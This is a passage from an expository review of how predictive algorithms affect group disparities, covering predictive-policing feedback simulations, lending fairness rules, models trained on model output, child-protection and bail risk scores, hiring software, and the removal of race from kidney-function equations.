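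Ensign and colleagues reused the Oakland data to test their correction, comparing the area with the most recorded drug crime (609 incidents) with a randomly chosen area (7 incidents). Survey estimates suggested that drug use was only about 1.6 times as common in the first area as in the second, so the first should have received 61 percent of the patrols the two shared. When only crimes found by patrols counted, the urn model sent every patrol to the first area. With the correction, that area's share settled around 61 percent. The shares assigned by PredPol's own algorithm fluctuated wildly from one simulated year to the next. The correction brought their average close to the right share, but they still fluctuated.

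Training only on crimes that victims report can also skew predictions. Akpinar and colleagues tested this in a simulation summarised by Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They generated artificial crimes for Bogotá using each district's rate of victimisation, then deleted some according to how often victims there go to the police. Both forecasting methods they tested predicted too few hotspots in districts where people rarely report crime. If two districts each have 100 robberies, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other, a model trained on reports will assign the first twice as many patrols. The harm in this case is too little protection, rather than the excessive police attention seen in Oakland. Akpinar's team did not simulate patrols, so their result shows an initial skew but not a feedback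 loop.

Crime reporting differs between areas, and under-reporting can begin with the victim or with the police. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed areas were less willing to complain. Under-reporting is hard to detect because there is no record of unreported crimes. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas, but warns that an unusual pattern doesn't prove that any crimes are missing.

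### The Baltimore comparison

Lum and Isaac didn't compare PredPol with the usual alternative, hot-spot policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and send officers where the crimes are densest. Semsar and colleagues simulated both methods in Baltimore for 300 days from 1 January 2019, using the city's crime records.

Each simulated officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75 percent chance. The next day's patrols depended on the crimes officers had detected and, in some runs, on residents' reports, which covered 40 percent of crimes. The researchers tried eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They compared PredPol with two hot-spot maps, one based on the past month and one on a year or more of history.

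On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap in police numbers between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of them. But its lead shrank. By the last day, the map with the longer history was the most accurate in six settings. PredPol's gaps also grew faster on most measures, and in more of the settings:

| Gap that grew over the 300 days | PredPol | One-month map | Longer-history map |
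|---|---|---|---|
| Among all neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, in police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, in share of police | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

On these results, a city would do better with PredPol for the first year but might later regret choosing it. Semsar and colleagues didn't run the simulation for longer, because real changes in crime would have become hard to separate from the effects of the feedback loop.

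With assault records, PredPol shifted policing towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes it shifted policing in most settings towards white ones, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. The shift towards white neighbourhoods also explains why some racial gaps narrowed. If a department starts with more police in Black neighbourhoods, this shift first closes the gap and may then open one in the other direction.

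This kind of loop has no inherent racial direction, because it enlarges whatever differences the record contains, including accidental ones. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by Chapman and colleagues in which crimes occurred at random across a map. PredPol still produced clear hotspots within 48 days, but none formed without feedback. Where the record reflects decades of unequal policing, the loop will tend to deepen the existing ranking, but it may not do so in another place or with another type of crime.

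The Baltimore findings depend on group labels, although the algorithms don't use them. Semsar and colleagues called a neighbourhood Black if it had more Black residents than residents of any other group, so one with 21 Black, 20 white and 10 Latino residents counts as Black. They also left out the three neighbourhoods where neither Black nor white residents were the largest group. Their measures cover the number of officers but not what the officers do, though they note that residents may experience the same police presence as protection in one neighbourhood and as a threat in another.

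### A fairness rule that can help or harm

Lending can create a feedback loop, because repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and the next lender looks at the score. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models one step of this loop to test whether fairness rules based on group labels help the group they are meant to protect.

In their simulation, a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default removes 150. A loan therefore raises the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is above about 67 percent. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank makes money on average only from people whose chance is above 80 percent. A bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score in this model, but it turns away people with chances between 67 and 80 percent, whose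 scores would have risen on average.

Demographic parity would require the bank to lend to the same share of each group. In a hypothetical example, the smaller group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 20 have a 70 percent chance and 60 have a 40 percent chance. A loan changes their scores on average by +52.5, +7.5 and −60 points respectively. The larger group has 900 applicants, whose chances are all either 90 or 40 percent. Without the requirement, the bank lends to everyone with a 90 percent chance. Under demographic parity, it still lends to all such applicants in the larger group, because turning them away would cost more, and it lends to more people in the smaller group until the shares match. The table gives the average change in score for each whole group.

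| Share of larger group with a 90% chance | Larger group | Smaller group, no rule | Smaller group, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +21.0 | +10.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | +31.5 | +10.5 | 0 |
| 80% | +42.0 | +10.5 | −12.0 |

The same rule raises the average score of the same 100 people, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, depending on how well off the other group is. Even when their average doesn't change, they miss out on the 10.5 points they would have gained without the rule. The gap between the groups widens in every row, with or without the rule, because the larger group always gains more. A profit-seeking bank can therefore widen a gap without using group labels, and a rule that uses them can widen it further.

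Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent too cautiously for the rule to do harm. Equal opportunity, which requires the bank to lend to the same share of those who would repay in each group, didn't lower the average in either case. But Liu and colleagues prove that each rule can do harm in a situation where the other helps.

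They also show that the rules look better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group, as it might if its records on the group were poor. The bank then lends the group too little to begin with, so a rule that makes it lend more is less likely to lead to too much lending.

Their alternative is to choose the loans that most improve the group's scores, within a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, this means lending to the 40 people with a 70 or 90 percent chance of repaying. The bank could do this without group labels by applying a threshold of two-thirds to everyone, although it would lose money on the 20 loans to people at 70 percent. The method requires the bank to predict how a loan will affect a borrower, which is harder than predicting repayment.

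The model leaves out any harm that refusal does to an applicant. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) points out that applicants refused by one bank may apply to several others, and that each application can lower their score further. Including that harm would make cautious lending look worse and strengthen the case for a rule.

### Models that train on model output

Developers train language and image models largely on material from the web, which increasingly includes the output of earlier models. This creates a feedback loop, because text and images produced by one model help train later ones.

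Whether a predictive system widens a gap over time depends on how it produces its output. If a model always returns the most likely description of a person, it describes only the most common group, and a successor trained on that output has no one else in its training data. A model that varies its descriptions in proportion to its training data passes on the same proportions. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, similarly conclude that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data.

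Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested chains of models, each trained on the outputs of the one before. In some chains the models passed on labels, and in others they also generated new images. On a collection of celebrity photographs, chains that did both cut accuracy by 15 percent and removed the minority group from the data completely. They also found that such a chain could create unfairness in data that started out balanced.

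Their remedy is to choose each batch of training examples so that every combination of group and label is properly represented. This requires group labels, which another classifier supplied in their experiments. A developer who had deleted the group labels on principle could not use this method, and a critic such as Keyes would object that software is again deciding who belongs to which group.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. In one version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after reading three real examples. The gap score reflects how differently the model recognised the professions of men and women, and a higher score is worse. The knowledge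 score is the percentage of correct answers on a general multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%.

| Round | Gap, real openings | Knowledge | Gap, three examples | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42 | 13.2 | 42 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42 | 16.4 | 41 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 40 | 18.8 | 39 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 36 | 15.6 | 29 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 34 | 13.9 | 27 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32 | 13.5 | 25 |

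Proskurina and colleagues conclude that unfairness grows before a model's general abilities visibly decline. The first round supports this, since the gap rose while knowledge barely changed, but later rounds are less clear. With real openings, the largest jump came after knowledge had already fallen considerably. With three examples, the gap rose and then returned almost to its starting point, by which time the model was doing no better than guessing on the knowledge test. The gap between men and women may have shrunk because the model had become bad at recognising everyone's profession.

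The test is also harsher than ordinary training, because each round used only the model's own biographies or continuations. Proskurina and colleagues cite other researchers who found that keeping enough human-written text in the training data can prevent or reduce the general decline. The model was also tiny by current standards, with about half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

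### Deterrence and other missing parts

Most of the policing simulations leave out crime prevention, the main reason for sending patrols. Suppose that sending every patrol to one district would halve its crime rate, and that smaller shares would reduce crime in proportion. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, the department that uses only last month's record would then settle at sending 57 percent of patrols to B, instead of moving towards 100 percent. As B receives more patrols, its crime rate falls until it matches A's, and the gap in patrols stops growing. This is balancing feedback, as opposed to reinforcing feedback. Which one dominates in a real city depends on how much patrols deter crime, and none of the simulations measured that.

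Simulated officers also always go where the algorithm sends them. In the Baltimore simulation, they detected crimes at a fixed rate, but Semsar and colleagues note that real officers may be more suspicious in an area that software has marked as dangerous, which would strengthen the loop. The same study treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so it could not capture the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found.

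She and colleagues are candid about the purpose of such work. Their software runs a loop many times with different settings to find out which choices matter most for fairness, and they say that it isn't meant to forecast what will happen in a particular place. The policing simulations are useful in the same way. They show that a department should log its patrols and weight its data accordingly, whatever the size of the effect. Estimating that size takes measurements from systems in use, such as the randomised trial in Los Angeles that Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler report in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*

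## What happened to group disparities where predictive systems were used

The closest real test of the policing simulations is an experiment that Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler ran in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. They randomly assigned each day's patrols to places chosen by either forecasting software or a crime analyst. Black, Latino and white people each made up about the same share of arrests on software days as on analyst days. Officers made more arrests in the places the software chose, but those places also had more crime, and arrests relative to crime were no higher. The team also measured deterrence, which most of the simulations leave out. Patrols that followed the software reduced crime by about 7 percent on average, while patrols that followed the analyst had no detectable effect.

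Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded the company behind PredPol. But the trial's main limit is that it compared PredPol with an analyst who also worked from police records, so both methods could have sent officers to neighbourhoods that police already watched too closely. PredPol days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so arrests from both went into the same crime record. A feedback loop would therefore have affected both methods and wouldn't have appeared as a difference between them.

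### Child protection in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, since August 2016, has the longest record of any system discussed here. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, the tool scores the report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove the child from the home within two years. A county worker called a screener, who has access to the score, decides whether to send an investigator. Race is not an input, but the tool draws on county records of child protection, courts, jail and other services, which contain many proxies for race. Screeners can also often learn a child's race from the caller or the files.

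If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child of 16 or younger, the default is to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to override it. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. They counted a report as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as white if it listed a white child and no Black children. Before the predictive tool was introduced, Black reports were 10.9 percentage points more likely than white ones to lead to an investigation. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller, a fall of about 30%. Part of the original gap reflected differences in the allegations and in the families' histories. Between reports with similar allegations and the same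 score from the tool, the gap fell by 3.1 points from 6.4.

A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the tool's effect from that of other changes in 2016. For removals from home, the researchers had a better comparison, between reports of neglect and reports of abuse. The tool could not affect abuse reports, because Pennsylvania law requires all of them to be investigated. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points more for neglect than for abuse, which is 48 percent of the earlier gap. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive rather than firm.

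The tool made the most difference among the highest-scoring reports, where the default was to investigate. The racial gap in investigations of these reports fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. Screeners also missed fewer serious cases. The share of reports they turned away in which a court removed a child within six months fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white reports and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues infer that the tool mainly added high-risk white families to those under investigation. The gap narrowed partly because more white families were investigated, and whether that is progress depends on whether one sees an investigation as protecting the child or burdening the family. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract with the county and disclose interests in a data analytics company.

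A different team's analysis of the same tool seems to contradict all this. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high risk and no others. They counted children instead of reports.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
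|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

They conclude that screeners reduce the racial disparities the tool would produce alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool was not designed to work without people. The first team compares screeners who have the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse's team compares them with screeners who don't have it. Both results can be true, as an invented county shows. It has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white reports, and 600 of the Black reports and 400 of the white ones get a high score.

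| | High-scoring Black reports investigated | High-scoring white reports investigated | Other reports investigated | Overall gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners alone | 60% | 45% | 35% | 11 |
| Screeners with a default | 65% | 65% | 35% | 6 |
| The tool alone | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20 |

Screeners in this county had been treating high-scoring white families more leniently than high-scoring Black families. The default ends that difference, so the overall gap falls from 11 points to 6. Letting the tool make the whole decision would raise the gap to 20 points, because more Black families have high scores.

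It is harder to explain why the gap falls by only 0.7 points in the table of real figures. Stapleton and colleagues did not adjust for changes in the kinds of reports, and they put little weight on the comparison with earlier years. Their records also start in 2015, while Rittenhouse and colleagues go back to 2010 and found that the gap just before the launch was below its earlier average. The size of the improvement therefore depends partly on how far back the baseline goes. Details of the data also affect the results. Stapleton's team first found that the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners using it, but after the county supplied corrected records, they found it was 2 points less accurate.

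### A randomised trial in Colorado

A county in Colorado tested a similar tool in a randomized trial. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, followed 4,681 children from 2,832 reports over 17 months. The teams who decided whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for only a random half of households. Race was again not an input, but unlike in Allegheny, no score triggered an investigation by default. The teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one.

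The researchers measured the results with hospital records, which neither the tool nor the child protection staff had produced. Children in households with a visible score had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries. The drop in injuries alone could just about be chance, but an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by a margin that chance would produce a little less than 5 percent of the time. The teams did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could focus more on what the caller had just reported.

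In the control group, teams investigated Black children nearly twice as often as other children with the same score. With the tool, they investigated Black children about 13 percentage points less often, and most of the drop was among children with low scores. But the county is overwhelmingly white and the trial included only about 170 Black children, so the true change could be much larger or close to zero. The health gaps between Black and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families also appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the study reported a highly significant reduction in the health gaps, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a fault in how a software command handled their data.

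Both child protection studies found that the racial gap narrowed, but among different families. In Allegheny it narrowed mostly among high-scoring families, where the default applied. In Colorado it narrowed among low-scoring ones, perhaps because a low score gave staff a reason to drop a suspicion. In both counties, staff had been treating Black families more strictly than others with similar records, and a score that did not use race moved them towards a common standard. Neither pattern fits the idea that a score simply passes on the inequality in its training data.

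### What judges and housing staff did with the scores

In Kentucky, a common standard had the opposite effect. The state has scored defendants since 1976. *Who decides* (McKay 2025) reports that the version in use from March 2011 scored them on twelve questions, such as whether they had a verified local address or had previously failed to appear in court. None of the questions was about race. Judges learned only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011 the legislature recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Until then, judges had done this in only 32 percent of low- and moderate-risk cases, though nine out of ten defendants were in those two groups.

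The scoring did not change in June 2011, so the economist Alex Albright could isolate the effect of the recommendation by comparing the groups it covered with high-risk defendants, whom it did not cover. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that judges made lenient decisions about 50 percent more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, she put the effect of the recommendation itself at 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off. She suggests that judges felt safer releasing someone when the legislature would share the blame for a bad outcome.

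In an earlier draft, Albright also compared Black and white defendants. Before the law took effect, judges treated the two groups about equally when their scores were low or moderate. Afterwards, white defendants with such scores were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than Black defendants given the same recommendation. The recommendation had raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Across all defendants, the gap was 9.3 points. If judges had always followed the recommendations, a gap of 3.3 points would have remained because Black defendants had somewhat higher scores.

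Most of the difference disappeared when Albright compared defendants who had come before the same judge, so it was mostly not a matter of individual judges reading the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Judges in counties with many Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants, and judges in mostly white counties followed it more often. She could not establish why. The rule took effect across the whole state on the same day, but it created a racial gap that hadn't existed before, largely because of where people lived.

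Kentucky officials did little to enforce the recommendation. The Intercept (2020) reported that judges faced no oversight of how they used the scores and no penalty for ignoring them, and that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016. In an American Constitution Society brief (2018) on Kentucky and Virginia, researchers found that such reforms had barely changed incarceration and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the scores. In Allegheny, by contrast, screeners must ask a supervisor before overriding the default, which may be why the gap among high-scoring reports stayed smaller there.

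These results don't show that officials should always follow the score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But staff in Colorado used information that the tool lacked, above all the current allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the scores mechanically there would have produced worse results and more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children.

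A gap can survive a new tool for reasons other than staff discretion. Allegheny County also uses scores to prioritise homeless people for supportive housing. Until 2020 its staff used a common interview questionnaire, which tended to give white clients higher risk scores than Black clients. The county replaced it with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a model that uses county records and leaves out race. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) found similar distributions of the new scores in both groups but no evidence that the gap in services had narrowed. More Black clients got places in housing programmes, but more white clients did too.

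One reason for the racial gap was the backup assessment. Some clients have too little history in the county's records for the model to work well, so staff also ask them a short set of questions. The client's final score is the higher of the two results, so the second assessment can move someone up the queue but never down. White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to have a second assessment, mainly because the county held less complete data on them, and they were much more likely than Black clients to get a place afterwards. Cheng and colleagues found no evidence of a racial gap among clients assessed only by the model. Eligibility rules that favour veterans and the long-term homeless explain some of the rest of the gap. The model would have passed an audit, since the gap arose in the procedure around it.

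### Measuring against equal rates

Researchers who study hiring software usually can't compare it with the recruiters it replaced, so they ask whether groups pass at equal rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records come from pymetrics, a company whose software assesses applicants through online games. The company trained its models to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current staff in a role from random players, and some positions shared a model. The models did not use race, and the company tried to remove bias from each one.

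American guidelines on discrimination treat a hiring method as suspect if one group passes at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group and the difference is too large to be chance. For all positions combined, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. The ratio of 0.90 meets the standard, as the company had earlier reported.

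Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position separately, because the guidelines apply to jobs. If one model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, and another does the reverse, together they recommend half of each group, yet each fails the four-fifths test. In the real data, 10.6 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.87 percent of all their applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3 percent of positions failed, and those positions received 14.74 percent of their applications.

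The figure of 25.87 percent counts applications, although the headline on Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, referred to more than a quarter of Black *applicants*. It also doesn't mean that the software rejected all of those applications. If the software had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the rate of the most successful group, 11,513 more applications would have passed, or about 29 percent of those sent there. The true totals may be higher, because the analysis left out the roughly 60 percent of applicants who had no race on record. The company's owner did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

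The study can't show whether the software made hiring more or less equal, because no recruiter assessed the same applicants. The nearest comparison is an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to large American companies. They concluded that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7 percent of positions. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the invented applicants were equally qualified, while Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the real applicants were. Both are far from zero, which is some reason to doubt that only software produces unequal results.

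Two studies of bail in New York City show how much the choice of comparison matters. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions with a simulated rule that released defendants according to predicted risk. They found that the rule could jail fewer people, including fewer Black and Hispanic people, without more crime. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* compared Black and white defendants who would be equally likely to miss court or commit a crime if released. A sophisticated model that did not use race still recommended release for the white defendants 8 percentage points more often. The first result is relevant to a reformer choosing between judges and a model, and the second to a defendant challenging the model in court.

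In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office used a model to flag applications that might contain errors or fraud, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored high. The country's data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax office €2.75 million.

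The Dutch case comes closer to the critics' charge than any of the American ones, because the designers treated a legal status as a sign of dishonesty. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. It is hard to say how much of this harm the model caused, because fraud teams also chose targets without it and very harsh repayment rules made every error worse. The regulator decided whether the tax office could lawfully use nationality, not how many families officials would have checked without using it.

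### What the outcome label measures

A model can be accurate and still widen a gap between groups if the outcome it predicts is a poor substitute for the one that matters. The standard example is an algorithm that hospitals used to select patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It predicted patients' costs, although the hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients. Sicker people cost more on average, but at the same level of health, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients, partly because they had less access to care.

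The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was close to calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. It was badly miscalibrated for illness. Among patients whose scores automatically qualified them for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. When the researchers trained new models on the same records, Black patients made up 14 percent of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost and 27 percent if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Doctors could also refer patients themselves, but their referrals made up for only a small part of the bias.

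The algorithm already excluded race, so removing that category could not have helped. Adding it would probably have made things worse, because the model could then have predicted Black patients' lower costs more precisely. The researchers improved the algorithm by changing the outcome it was trained to predict.

The Allegheny housing model raises a similar worry. It is trained on three outcomes in the year after an assessment: a stay in jail, a hospital stay for mental health or addiction, and four or more visits to an emergency room. The two hospital outcomes count only care paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because all three outcomes record contact with an institution, a homeless person who is ill but avoids hospitals, or isn't enrolled in Medicaid, can appear to be at lower risk than someone in the same condition whose care is counted. Cheng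 and colleagues did not test whether this affects one race more than another.

The hiring models learned to recognise people who resembled an employer's current staff. If the employer had rarely hired Black people for a position, or had hired only those with a particular background, the model could learn that pattern without information about race. Bommasani and colleagues could not check whether the recommended applicants did the job better.

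In child protection, the label is removal from home, which county staff and courts decide. Rittenhouse and colleagues also use removals to judge whether screeners made mistakes, assuming that courts remove only children who have been mistreated. They acknowledge that this isn't always true, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often courts get it wrong. If courts remove Black children too readily, though, the tool will overstate the risk for Black families, and the researchers' measure of missed cases will contain the same error. The Colorado hospital records are valuable for this reason. Grimon and Mills found that higher scores went with more harm in those records, so the scores at least partly reflected danger to children as well as the habits of officials.

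### How long the studies lasted

Much of the research on health algorithms doesn't observe anyone using them. A review for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality found 63 studies on whether such algorithms widen or narrow racial and ethnic gaps. Fifty-one were modelling exercises, five compared outcomes before and after a change, and one was a randomised trial. Some studies found that algorithms narrowed the gaps, some that they widened them, and some that they had no effect. For instance, a new system for allocating donated kidneys reduced disparities, while a protocol for patients with chest pain made no significant difference to the outcomes measured.

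The field studies of child protection and policing observe people using a system for months or a few years, while critics say that categories harden over decades. The Los Angeles experiments ran for months. The Colorado trial ran for 17 months, after which the county showed scores for every family who came back, leaving no control group for measuring longer effects. Allegheny has the longest record, but its data end in September 2019, three years after the launch. The overall gap in investigations there dropped sharply in the first year and then began to widen again, though the improvement among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

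Whether a risk score seems to mean the same thing for every race can depend on how long researchers follow people after release. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) reanalyzed data on COMPAS defendants in Broward County, comparing people of different races in the same risk category. In the first seven months after release, there was no clear racial difference in how soon they were rearrested. With a longer follow-up, a difference appeared, mostly among people whom COMPAS had rated low risk. The researchers suspect that the effects of unequal housing, work and social support add up over time, though they did not measure any of these.

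A predictive tool could also entrench disparities through the records it uses. The developers of the Colorado tool report that most of its predictive power comes from a family's earlier contact with child protection. An investigation that finds nothing still adds to that history, and may raise the family's score the next time someone reports them. If staff investigate one group more often for a few years, its members would have longer records in later decisions, much as the patrolled district does in the feedback simulations. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same families through several reports, with some randomly assigned to staff who never see a score, and nobody has yet done so for long enough to tell.

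Screening models may also entrench disparities in hiring. Among people who applied to ten positions that pymetrics screened, 4 percent failed at all ten, more than would be expected if each employer judged them independently. Long unemployment makes the next interview less likely, so repeated rejections caused by a weakness shared across one company's models could reduce the same people's chances with other employers. Bommasani and colleagues reported four years of applications as a single total, so they could not say whether the racial differences grew or shrank over that time.

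## What happened when race was taken out of medical calculations

The scores used in Allegheny, Colorado and Kentucky never had race as an input, so they can't show the effect of removing it. American medicine offers a more direct test. For decades doctors used formulas with a race correction, and since 2021 medical organisations have removed the correction from several of them. Black patients gained care in some cases and lost it in others.

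### The kidney multiplier

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood they filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. A lower estimate, or eGFR, means weaker kidneys. The older American equations had this form:

eGFR = f(creatinine, age, sex) × k

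Two equations for estimating kidney function raised the result for patients recorded as Black. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, the equation called MDRD multiplied it by 1.210, and its successor, CKD-EPI, by 1.159. Two people with the same blood test, age and sex could therefore get results 21 percent apart under MDRD, or 16 percent apart under CKD-EPI, if only one was recorded as Black.

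The multiplier came from an average difference in the studies behind the equations, where Black participants tended to have more creatinine in their blood than other participants whose kidneys filtered equally well. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, recount the justification that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". If muscle were the cause, a formula could have used some measure of muscle. Instead, the equations applied the same multiplier to a frail Black woman of 80 as to a Black weightlifter, and none to a white weightlifter. Richmond and Grubbs (2022), in *How Abolition of Race-Based Medicine Is Necessary to American Health Justice*, see racial essentialism, the belief that races differ by nature, as especially persistent in kidney medicine. The muscle explanation is a clear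 case of reification as mistake, because the developers attributed a difference between samples of people to a trait of a race.

A race multiplier can improve an equation's fit even if the explanation for it is wrong. In 2021, the kidney specialist Lesley Inker and colleagues compared estimates with directly measured filtration. The CKD-EPI equation with its multiplier typically overestimated Black patients' filtration by 3.7 units, and with the multiplier deleted it underestimated their filtration by 7.1. A new equation fitted without race underestimated Black patients' filtration by 3.6 units and overestimated everyone else's by 3.9. Compared with the original equation, it therefore had a similar-sized error in the opposite direction for Black patients and a larger error for everyone else. The estimates are also rough for individuals. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association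 of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, found that common estimates corresponded poorly with measured filtration in 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease.

The direction of the error matters for patients with failing kidneys, who can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. Waiting time helps decide who gets the next kidney from a dead donor. A woman whose creatinine, age and sex give an estimate of 18 qualifies if her clinic records her as white. If it records her as Black, the multiplier of 1.159 raises her estimate to 20.9, and she doesn't qualify. The older multiplier raises it to 21.8.

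A Black patient would start gaining priority for a kidney transplant only when her estimated filtration before the race multiplier fell to 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159). If her filtration were falling by 1.5 units a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 would take about 1.8 years, during which a white patient with identical blood tests would be gaining priority. Obayemi and colleagues cite earlier modelling that put the typical delay at 1.9 years.

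### Giving back the waiting time

In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donated organs, banned race-based estimates from July 2022. The ban helped patients who had not yet joined the waiting list but, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out, did nothing for Black patients already on the list, who had joined late or started their waiting time late because of the old equations.

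The network therefore decided to correct the waiting times of Black patients affected by the race term. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* reports that its board unanimously approved the policy, effective 5 January 2023. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, by Lyden, Miller and colleagues, describes how it works. A hospital must document that a Black patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or less without it. The network then backdates the patient's waiting time to the date of that result. Hospitals had a year to check everyone on their lists, and must also check new candidates.

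Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 adult candidates, 31.1 percent of them Black, and transplants from January 2022 to June 2025. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits the trend in monthly figures before a policy and tests for a jump when the policy starts. The comparison group was candidates of other races, who got no extra time under the policy.

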